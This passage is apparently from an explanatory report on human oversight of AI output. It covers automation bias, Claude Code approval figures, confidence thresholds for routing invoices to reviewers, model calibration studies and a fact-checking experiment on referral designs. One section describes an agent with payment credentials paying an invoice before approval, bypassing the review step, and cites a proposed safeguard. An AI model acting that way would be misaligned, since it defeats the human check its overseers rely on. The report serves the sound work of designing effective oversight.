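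More time would not help a reviewer who lacks the facts. The duplicate invoice from the packaging supplier has the right name, amount and address, so a reviewer who sees only the scan and the AI's reading of it would not find a fault however long she looked. She needs the list of recent payments to spot the duplicate. If the supplier had billed for boxes that never arrived, she would need the warehouse records instead.

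People defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. The AI's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. An explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it doesn't give the reviewer separate evidence, as a payment history would.

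Data from Claude Code fit this pattern. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A user can compare a plan with what she wants, but she may find it hard to foresee the effects of a technical command. The gap could also have other causes. Most single actions are probably harmless, and people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another.

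### When checking means doing the work again

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that for much of what general-purpose AI does, no amount of extra information makes review worthwhile. Their example is policing. An older police tool might produce a risk score, and the officer who receives it doesn't check the calculation but uses what else she knows about the case to decide whether the score makes sense. A language model that summarises a case file does the officer's analysis for her and presents it in fluent prose. To find an error in the summary, she must already know what a correct one would contain, or work it out from the file. A proper check therefore leaves no saving, and the organisation can save more of her time only by accepting a weaker check.

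In the invoice example, staff used to spend 30 minutes on each invoice, which costs $20 at the reviewers' rate of pay. If redoing the whole job caught 90% of the AI's errors, it would prevent an average loss of $7.20 per invoice, so the company would lose $12.80 each time. The six-minute review catches fewer errors, but it costs $4 and prevents an average loss of $5.60. It saves money because comparing an amount with a scan is much quicker than processing the invoice from scratch.

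Many outputs are quicker to check than to produce. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a minute to check, and a programmer can run tests on code that would have taken her days to write. Naito excludes such work from his argument about overloaded reviewers, which covers only fields where no mechanical check can establish that an answer is correct.

A quick check finds only the errors it is designed to find. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was often unfit for use. Omissions take especially long to find. A reviewer can compare a quotation in a contract summary with the original in a minute, but has to read the contract to discover that the summary leaves out a penalty clause.

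Relins and Birks are right about omissions and errors of judgement, but their argument is much weaker for mistakes that a reviewer can compare with a record. They also treat checking as all or nothing, although a reviewer who verifies only the three most important claims may catch a good share of the serious errors in a tenth of the time a full check would take. But the errors that are easiest for people to verify are often easy for software to verify too. A company that automates those checks leaves its reviewers to look for omissions and errors of judgement, where Relins and Birks's objection is strongest.

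### Two readings of the Claude Code figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by Claude), compared with 5% for new users.

One reading is that people become complacent because the agent's actions have nearly always been harmless, so they stop looking at the actions and then stop the agent from asking permission. The later figures on permission requests support this reading. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests and that 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command.

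The other reading, which Anthropic prefers, is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt the agent. Once they let it run, they have to step in when it goes wrong, but they can keep their attention for the few decisions that matter instead of making dozens of small ones. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

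The number of interruptions doesn't show how well people catch errors, because many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study also compares different people, since only those who liked the tool enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time of the study, and some of these users may have wanted to turn that off from the start.

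Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what share of Claude's harmful actions users stop in time when they watch it work. Nobody has measured this. The experiment with planted commands measured the share users stop through permission requests and found it to be very low. The two readings may also describe the same people, who were right that clicking through requests protected them very little but may or may not be watching closely enough to make up for it.

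### Amazon's objection to repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued more generally against approval in a June 2026 interview with the technology site The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well and then become mediocre, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who runs to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

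Brandwine links this to the "normalization of deviance", a term that Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, credits to the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It means that people in an organisation become so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer notice. A reviewer who approves one invoice unread, and sees nothing bad happen, finds it easier to do it again. Brandwine offered an analogy without measurements, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is what he would predict.

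Amazon still uses human review, however. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes to its software after internal documents described a "trend of incidents". Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools and that AI-written code had not caused it. A report from its cloud business, AWS, advises companies to start new agents with human approval and give them more freedom only once they prove reliable, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026). An AWS engineer has since told Mint, in *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, that people should be "on the loop", meaning that managers set the limits on what agents can do.

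These positions are compatible if the type of review matters. Brandwine's objection applies to one person approving a long stream of small, similar actions. A senior engineer who reads a few substantial changes a day has more to think about each time and more reason to expect a problem. The company's invoice reviewers, who each handle more than 70 similar cases a day, are much closer to the situation Brandwine objects to.

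### The invoice example with weak reviewers

Suppose the reviewers' detection rate is 0.3 instead of 0.7. They notice 60 of the month's 200 wrong invoices and approve the other 140. Reviewing everything still costs $40,000 but saves only $24,000, so the company loses $16,000 a month instead of gaining $16,000. The AI would have to be wrong on 3.33% of invoices, rather than 1.43%, for review to break even.

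If reviewers miss errors because they rush, the review may also cost less. At two minutes per invoice, a company that employed only as many reviewers as it needed would spend about $13,300 to save the same $24,000, so even a poor review could pay for itself. A thorough review would still be the better buy, because the extra four minutes per invoice would cost about $26,700 and save another $32,000.

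A manager would have trouble noticing any of this. She would see rejected invoices fall from 140 a month to 60 and could easily conclude that the AI had improved. If she still believed her reviewers caught 70% of errors, she would estimate that the AI now made 86 a month. Naito points out more generally that an institution responds to the errors it observes, which are only those its reviewers catch.

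In both cases the review costs more than it saves, so she might sensibly end it. If the AI has improved, the company would then lose about $34,000 a month. If the reviewers have got worse, it would lose $80,000 a month, and repairing the review would have been the better decision.

### What improves detection

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out which of these has happened. The company could add 100 wrong invoices to the month's queue and count how many the reviewers reject. This would take ten hours of reviewing time and cost $400. The result would usually be within about nine percentage points of the true rate, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.3.

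Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airport security uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. But a company that plants errors must make sure it removes every planted invoice before the evening payment. The result also holds only for the kinds of error it planted, since reviewers who catch every misread amount may still miss duplicates.

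Rotating people between tasks is cheaper, but it only addresses tiredness. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hours of watching and rest kept up their initial performance. Seven reviewers could swap between checking invoices and answering suppliers' questions without much disruption. The breast-screening trial suggests that professionals may gain less from this than Mackworth's volunteers did.

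A stronger remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design with 199 people in 2021, along with one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses its review screen by asking staff which they prefer may well pick a less effective one.

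Answering first also takes longer, and for a long document it means doing the work again. For an invoice, the reviewer can answer just part of the case first, by typing in the amount and the supplier from the scan before the AI's reading appears. If this raised the time per invoice from six minutes to nine and the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.8, each review would cost $6 and prevent $6.40 of losses, so it would barely be worthwhile. The company might reserve this method for larger bills.

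Companies that require a reason for each approval expect reviewers to take more care when they have to justify themselves. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A box marked "reason" may not have that effect, because a reviewer with 70 invoices to clear can type "checked" every time. The company would do better to ask for a detail she has to look up, such as the date and amount of the last payment to the same supplier. She would then have to open the payment history, where she would see that the company paid the packaging supplier $400 two weeks ago.

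## How does a system decide which cases to send to a person?

The company can pick out the riskier invoices for human review based on fixed rules, the AI's confidence, disagreement between models, whether an action can be undone, or the AI's requests for help.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends a case to a person when the case meets a condition set in advance. An accounts department might hold every invoice above $5,000, every invoice without an order number and the first invoice from any new supplier. These rules cost little to run and are easy to explain to an auditor. They apply regardless of the AI's confidence, so they can stop a wrong invoice to which the AI gives a 99% confidence score.

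But a rule catches only what its author foresaw, and a supplier who knows the $5,000 limit can get under it by splitting a $9,000 bill in two. Rules that hold unfamiliar documents are useful because AI systems often read them less well. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) reports that a prototype for reading insurance claims produced lower-quality results when it did not recognise a document type and had to use a general template.

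### Confidence thresholds and Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the standard rule for setting a confidence threshold, the score below which a case goes to a person. Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of being wrong about an invoice, an error costs *L*, and sending the invoice to a person costs *c*. Accepting the AI's answer then costs *p* × *L* on average, while referring the invoice costs *c*. The company should refer it if:

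*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as: confidence < 1 − *c*/*L*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system should decide alone only if it is more than 80% confident. In the invoice example, a review costs $4 and an error $400, so the threshold is 99%.

This version assumes that the person always finds the right answer. A reviewer who notices only a share *d* of errors leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, which adds to the cost of referral. Subtracting this loss from both sides of the inequality gives *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the break-even rule for review. With a detection rate of 0.7, the threshold falls to 98.6%, because a less reliable review prevents less of the expected loss.

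A default threshold can be far from the right one. The insurance prototype filters out readings that score below 0.7, which by Chow's rule makes sense if a review costs 30% as much as an error, or $4 for a review and about $13 for an error. That threshold may be reasonable for collecting data to analyze, but it would be much too low for paying invoices.

The score also has to cover the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines confidence as the probability that every critical fact in a document is right. If the AI reads each of four fields correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right on only 96% of invoices. An invoice with a score of 99% on every field should still go to a reviewer.

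### The routing calculation

Suppose the AI marks 8,000 invoices as confident, of which 0.5% are wrong, and 2,000 as uncertain, of which 8% are wrong. (This separates the errors better than the scores of 99% and 94% used earlier to explain calibration.)

| | Confident | Uncertain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong invoices | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $32,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
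| Errors that reviewers catch | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Losses prevented | $11,200 | $44,800 | $56,000 |
| Net result of review | −$20,800 | +$36,800 | +$16,000 |

Reviewing only the uncertain invoices more than doubles the company's gain and takes a fifth of the time, but 88 errors escape instead of 60. Reviewers miss 48 of them, and nobody looks at the other 40. The 28 extra errors cost the company $11,200, while it saves $32,000 on reviewing.

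The potential loss varies widely between invoices around the $400 average. If $50,000 is at risk on an invoice that the AI marks as confident, a $4 review prevents an average loss of $175 (0.5% × 0.7 × $50,000), so it is well worth doing. Reviewing a confident invoice pays for itself once an error would cost more than about $1,140. For an uncertain invoice, the figure is about $71, so the company could approve an uncertain $50 bill without review. A threshold based on confidence alone would wrongly skip review of the $50,000 invoice and send the $50 bill to a person unnecessarily.

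### How reliable are the scores?

Many companies get a confidence score by asking a language model for one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on open problems in mathematics. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving and to estimate its chances on each. On the 87 problems that turned out to be valid, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%.

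The estimates were still useful for ranking. In pairs of one problem the model solved and one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect ones. A company can correct poor calibration by checking how often past cases with each score were right, but this doesn't fix a poor ranking, because the right and wrong cases have the same scores.

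A model can answer accurately and still give unreliable confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured how far their stated probabilities were from the results. The best two models did about as well as a human volunteer, and five did worse than guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

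Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about made-up financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, that figure almost matched its accuracy if it was given only the relevant documents. It was slightly overconfident if it had to find them among others. A company that switches models therefore needs to reset its confidence threshold, even if the new model is just as accurate.

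Results on invoices are less encouraging. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on reading fields from invoices and advertising orders. The models' own confidence signals ranked a correct reading above a wrong one only 54 to 74% of the time. To keep errors to at most 10% of accepted fields, the bank could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields without review.

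Jin and colleagues then trained a separate scoring system on other evidence: whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar documents, whether it passes format rules, and whether it matches another model's reading. With this score, the bank could accept 49 to 72% of fields at the same error limit.

These figures may understate what a stronger model can do unaided, because one of the two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst calibration in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. But a 10% error limit is far looser than the 0.5% in the invoice example. With a 5% limit, the improved system could accept only 28% of fields on the real invoices.

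### Disagreement between models

A company can have the AI read each invoice more than once and send it to a person if the readings differ. But asking the same model the same question again adds little. Jin and colleagues asked five times and found that for many errors, the model returned the same wrong value every time.

Comparing a model's answers to two different prompts works better. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read invoices with two prompts. The first asked for each field in turn, which tends to make the model invent a value when the field is missing. The second asked it to list whatever values it found, which made it more likely to miss a value than to invent one. Adding a comparison of the two readings improved his scoring system more than any other step. Among the fields with the highest scores, 99.1% were right, compared with 73% overall. Kumar works for a company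 that sells document software, and his test set had only 267 fields.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Sánchez found that errors were correlated across models from six companies, although the strength of the correlation depended on how he graded the answers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models forecast whether AI agents would complete programming tasks. All three made the same forecast for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

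Disagreement between models is therefore a stronger reason to send a case to a person than agreement is to skip human review. Two models would probably agree completely about the duplicate packaging bill, for example, because both would read it correctly.

### Irreversible actions

Some companies require a person's approval before any action they cannot undo. This has people check the actions where an error would do the most damage, although it does not help the company find errors. In terms of Chow's rule, it roughly picks out cases with a large *L*.

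An approval step protects the company only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that held the payment credentials could pay an invoice while the reviewer was still reading it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the credentials for an irreversible action to a separate piece of software, which would pay an invoice only if it found a recorded approval for that exact version.

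The company also has to decide what counts as irreversible. It may never recover a payment, so under a strict definition people would have to review all 10,000 invoices. It is better to have them review changes to suppliers' bank details, because such changes are rare and a fraudulent one could send many later payments to a thief.

### Requests for help

An AI agent can also stop and ask a person. This can catch problems that no rule covers, such as an invoice that mentions a discount agreed by phone. But an agent asks only if it notices the problem, and agents tend to overestimate the quality of their work.

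Kaddour and colleagues had models judge finished code that agents running on the same models had written for 100 difficult tasks.

| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. But with GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it did not help distinguish them. Similarly, the GPT and Claude agents' estimates usually fell as they worked through a task, whether they went on to succeed or fail.

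A company can use requests for help alongside its other triggers, but it should not treat the absence of a request as a sign that the work is correct.

### When the person is better, and when they are busy

Chow's rule is based on how likely the AI is to be wrong, but a referral helps only if the person is likely to do better. "Learning to defer" trains a system to compare the AI with the person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

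Suppose the AI is wrong on 8% of both smudged invoices and invoices with complicated tax rules, and each error loses the company an average of $400. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors on smudged invoices but only 10% of the tax errors, so each review prevents an average loss of $28.80 on a smudged invoice and $3.20 on a tax invoice. If a review costs $4, only the smudged invoices are worth reviewing, even though the AI is equally uncertain about both. The company should find a reviewer who knows tax or leave the tax invoices to the AI.

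In some work, people may be worse than the AI on average. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with human reviewers at deciding whether to approve or dispute legal invoices, and experienced lawyers scored below even the weakest model. The lawyers could still have been better on particular kinds of invoice, and a system that learns when to defer to people would try to identify those kinds. But it gets feedback from people only on the cases it refers to them, so if it stops sending them tax invoices, it will not learn that a new reviewer is good at them.

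The number of cases a system can send also depends on how many reviewers there are. Reviewing the 2,000 uncertain invoices would take 200 hours a month, but one full-time reviewer has 160 hours, enough for 1,600 invoices. If the company employs only her, it should rank the invoices by how much loss a review is expected to prevent and send her the top 1,600.

Invoices also arrive unevenly, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the penalty for a referral depend on the current queue. The same invoice might go to a person on a quiet morning but straight to payment at the busy end of the month. This uses the reviewer's time well, but it would be hard to justify to a customer whose insurance claim nobody read because the office was busy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how much work a person has already done, since their accuracy can change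 over the day.

### The errors that never reach the queue

The main weakness of exception handling is that it misses confident errors. In a payment document described by Jin and colleagues, Gemini named the wrong company as the customer with 98.8% confidence, while a second model named the right one with 95.0%. With a 98% threshold, the system would have accepted the wrong answer and sent the right one to a person.

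In the routing calculation, 40 of the 200 errors are on invoices the system was confident about. If there were more of these errors, the advantage of routing would shrink and eventually disappear. The table keeps the total at 200 errors and the number of uncertain invoices at 2,000.

| Confident errors | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that escape | Net gain from reviewing only uncertain invoices |
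|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 112 | 88 | $36,800 |
| 100 | 70 | 130 | $20,000 |
| 144 | 39 | 161 | $7,680 |

Reviewing everything still gains $16,000 and lets 60 errors through in each case, and it becomes the better choice once more than about 57% of the errors are confident. In Sánchez's test, when the models had to find the evidence among other documents, 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about half when revised grading accepted more answers as correct. A company with a threshold near 99% would let fewer confident errors through, but the 20% in the invoice example could easily be too optimistic.

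The company can tell which row of the table it is in only by checking a sample of the invoices that the AI marked as confident. The number of rejected invoices is not enough, because it also falls when the AI improves.

Better calibration would not solve the whole problem, because the score may not measure what matters. Jin and colleagues' system estimates whether the AI has read a value correctly. The duplicate packaging bill would deserve a high score by that measure, even though the company should not pay it.

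### How thresholds drift

Managers can raise the automation rate by lowering the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the uncertain invoices score 95% and the other 1,000 score 89%, and that both scores are accurate. Lowering the threshold to 94% would raise the automation rate from 80% to 90% and save $4,000 a month in review costs. It would also let through 35 errors that reviewers would have caught, at a cost of $14,000. The saving appears in the department's budget immediately, while the losses may turn up months later or never be discovered.

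*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets out a stricter procedure. The company first decides how much error it will accept and what share of documents its staff can review. It then chooses a threshold using one set of past documents and tests it on another. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify to work alone. The company must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors, because it could then keep adjusting it until the system passed by luck.

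A fixed threshold can also become wrong over time. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that providers sometimes update their models without notice, so the same instructions start to produce different behaviour. New kinds of document can have a similar effect. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that accuracy can fall as the incoming data change, even though the system shows no obvious fault. A score of 99% might then mean that the AI is right 97% of the time, which is low enough to justify review.

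### Rules learned from reviewers

Reviewers' past decisions can help a company improve its routing. If they keep correcting the same supplier's tax code, the company can add an automatic check for it. If they have approved a supplier's last 50 invoices, the company might stop sending them that supplier's invoices.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested two handwritten rules for skipping review against records of what people had decided. One skipped code changes that affected only documentation, and it rarely conflicted with the human decisions. The other skipped short, apparently low-risk passages of machine-translated Wikipedia articles that had passed automatic checks. It conflicted with the recorded decision in about 63% of the cases it skipped. Many of these conflicts may have been about style, since people often edit a translation that is already usable. But the automatic checks did not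 cover problems such as awkward phrasing, which people had corrected.

They also tried reusing a past decision when the same passage came up again. About a third of the time, the reused decision differed from what the person actually did. A single earlier approval is therefore weak evidence, even for an identical case.

Rules based on approvals can also repeat the reviewers' mistakes. In the routing calculation, reviewers approve 1,888 of the 2,000 uncertain invoices, and 48 of those approvals are wrong. A system that learns from these decisions will treat all 1,888 as correct. If the 48 errors have nothing in common, they may do little harm. But if reviewers regularly miss duplicates because they do not check the payment history, the system may learn to treat similar invoices as safe and stop sending them to people.

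Hurried reviewers make this worse, because the more they approve without looking, the less review seems necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues would therefore not let a rule skip review just because it matches past decisions. They would also require someone to state which cases the rule covers, what its automatic checks test and which errors those checks would miss. For a rule that skips review of bills from trusted suppliers, the listed errors would have to include a bill that the company has already paid.

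## Does sending only some cases to people beat having them review everything?

In the routing calculation, reviewing only the uncertain invoices earned the company more than reviewing all of them, but let 28 more errors through. Full review looked more accurate because the example assumes that reviewers never reject a correct invoice. Real reviewers sometimes overrule the AI when it is right, and if they do this often enough, reviewing everything costs more and also produces more errors.

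Suppose reviewers wrongly change a share *f* of the AI's correct decisions. Review then reduces the number of errors only if:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Review reduces errors only if reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. Among the 8,000 high-confidence invoices, reviewers catch 28 errors but could wrongly change any of the 7,960 correct invoices, so review adds errors overall if they wrongly change more than about one correct invoice in 284. Among the 2,000 low-confidence invoices, they catch 112 errors, and the threshold is about one in 16. The same reviewer could therefore reduce errors among the low-confidence invoices and increase them among the high-confidence ones.

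Earlier research gave some reason to expect this. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled the results of many experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining the two tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them where the AI was better. In most of these experiments a person made every final decision, so the average is weak evidence about systems that refer only some cases to people.

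### A test with fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, compared the two arrangements directly. The economists recruited American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web before giving their own. GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further $20.

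In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, for a total of 45,030 judgements. The economists used these to estimate a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the statement is true.

They then compared this curve with the AI's own accuracy. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, its more likely answer is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). For example, at *x* = 0.81 the AI answers "true" and is right 81% of the time, while at 0.24 it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time. Letting the AI decide is more accurate wherever *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

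| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | A person who sees this probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

When the AI's probability was 0.81, people corrected some of its wrong answers but changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. People and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.69. The most accurate arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and send people the statements inside it, along with the AI's probability.

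The economists could also use the curve to predict how other arrangements would perform without testing each one. They assumed that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is given. For example, if the AI refers a group of statements of which 57% are true but doesn't show its estimates, a person who knows only that share should be right *V*(0.57), or 64%, of the time.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every arrangement.

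| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything with its advice | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything with advice at only three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
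| AI decides everything | 73.3% | Not part of the test | None |
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw. In the first two rows, the measured accuracy combines participants' answers on the referred statements with the AI's known accuracy on the others.

Sending people only the uncertain statements beat having them decide everything with the AI's advice by 2.6 percentage points and took less than half as much of their time. It also beat full automation by 1.6 points, so the people improved the result. But when they decided everything with advice, they did about as well as the AI alone.

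Referring some statements to people produced 16 more right answers per 1,000 than full automation, but a quarter of all statements still ended up with the wrong answer. The referred statements were hard for people too, who were expected to get only about 64% of them right. A case can therefore still be wrong after it has been through a company's exception queue.

Showing people the AI's probability on the referred statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its probabilities carried little information. This suggests that a company could avoid automation bias by hiding the AI's answer from the people who handle exceptions, without losing much accuracy. Advice helped more when people had to decide every statement, adding about 3.5 points. Advice with only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked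 as well as exact probabilities.

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people.

### Why people did worse than their adviser

Participants could have matched the AI's accuracy by always choosing the answer it rated more likely, so a perfectly rational participant would have done at least as well as the AI. The participants fell short mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's advice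 would have added only 0.1.

The participants showed some automation bias and some of what looks like its opposite. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, and then sometimes overruled it based on that shorter review. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI could make their decisions worse. Learning how often their own firm opinions are wrong would help them more.

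Experts may have a different problem. In an earlier study, Agarwal and different co-authors found that professional radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight but were not overconfident in their own reading.

A company can tell whether its reviewers help by checking the decisions they changed. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors if more than half of the changes are right. Suppose reviewers overrule the AI on 50 high-confidence invoice decisions in a month, and later evidence shows that the AI was right on 35 of them. The reviewers corrected 15 errors and introduced 35, although a dashboard that counts every override as a caught error would show 50 successes.

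### What a better model changes

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, with web access. The result is an estimate, because they had the model assess 5,000 of the statements but assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as the 2024 participants had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
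|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from referral over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Having people decide everything goes from slightly better than the AI alone to 3.4 points worse, because the AI now gives more right answers that people can replace with wrong ones. The GPT-4o figures differ a little from those in the experiment because they cover only the 5,000 statements.

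The better model still refers about one statement in seven, but most of these lie near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. In every 1,000 statements, people would decide 139 and get about four more right than the AI would, or one for every 35 referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. At the prices in the invoice example, 35 reviews cost $140 and an error costs $400, so referral would still pay for itself, but it would not if the error were a wrong tag on a photograph.

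The 0.4-point difference is also too small to measure reliably with these statements. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and concluded that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The model's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and it is unclear how correcting the official answers would change the comparison with people. The model also tended to round its probabilities, which adds some noise.

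The assumption about people is harder to check. Participants who knew that a model was usually right might defer to it more, which would reduce the harm from having them decide everything. They might also check less, which would make them less useful on the statements it refers to them.

### How far the fact-checking results carry over

The range from 0.33 to 0.69 comes from members of the public who spent about 45 seconds on each statement. An accounts reviewer who has worked with a supplier for ten years, and can ring its office, might beat an AI that is 90% confident. A company would have to estimate its own *V*(*x*) by recording how often its reviewers are right at each level of confidence. This requires knowing the correct answers, which the experiment's participants saw after every statement but people who check invoices rarely learn.

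Agarwal and colleagues also treated both kinds of error as equally bad. In accounts payable, a wrong payment may cost $400, while a wrongly held invoice may take only a phone call to sort out. Suppose that call costs $20 and reviewers hold 1% of the correct invoices in the confident group. They would add about 80 errors while catching 28, but the added errors would cost about $1,600 and the caught ones would have cost $11,200. Even without the added errors, review would lose money on this group because it costs $32,000. With insurance claims, the added errors could outweigh the caught ones, since a wrongly refused claim may do much more harm than a small overpayment.

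The AI's scores were also unusually well calibrated, because the economists had corrected GPT-4o's raw scores against the known answers to almost 42,000 statements. Few companies have that many checked cases, so their AI may keep some cases that it should have sent to a person.

Finally, the statements were politically neutral. People judging a claim about an election or a complaint against a colleague may want a particular answer to be right, and the experiment did not test how they would use the AI's advice.

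### A field trial in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI scores to decide how much human attention each mammogram received. Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

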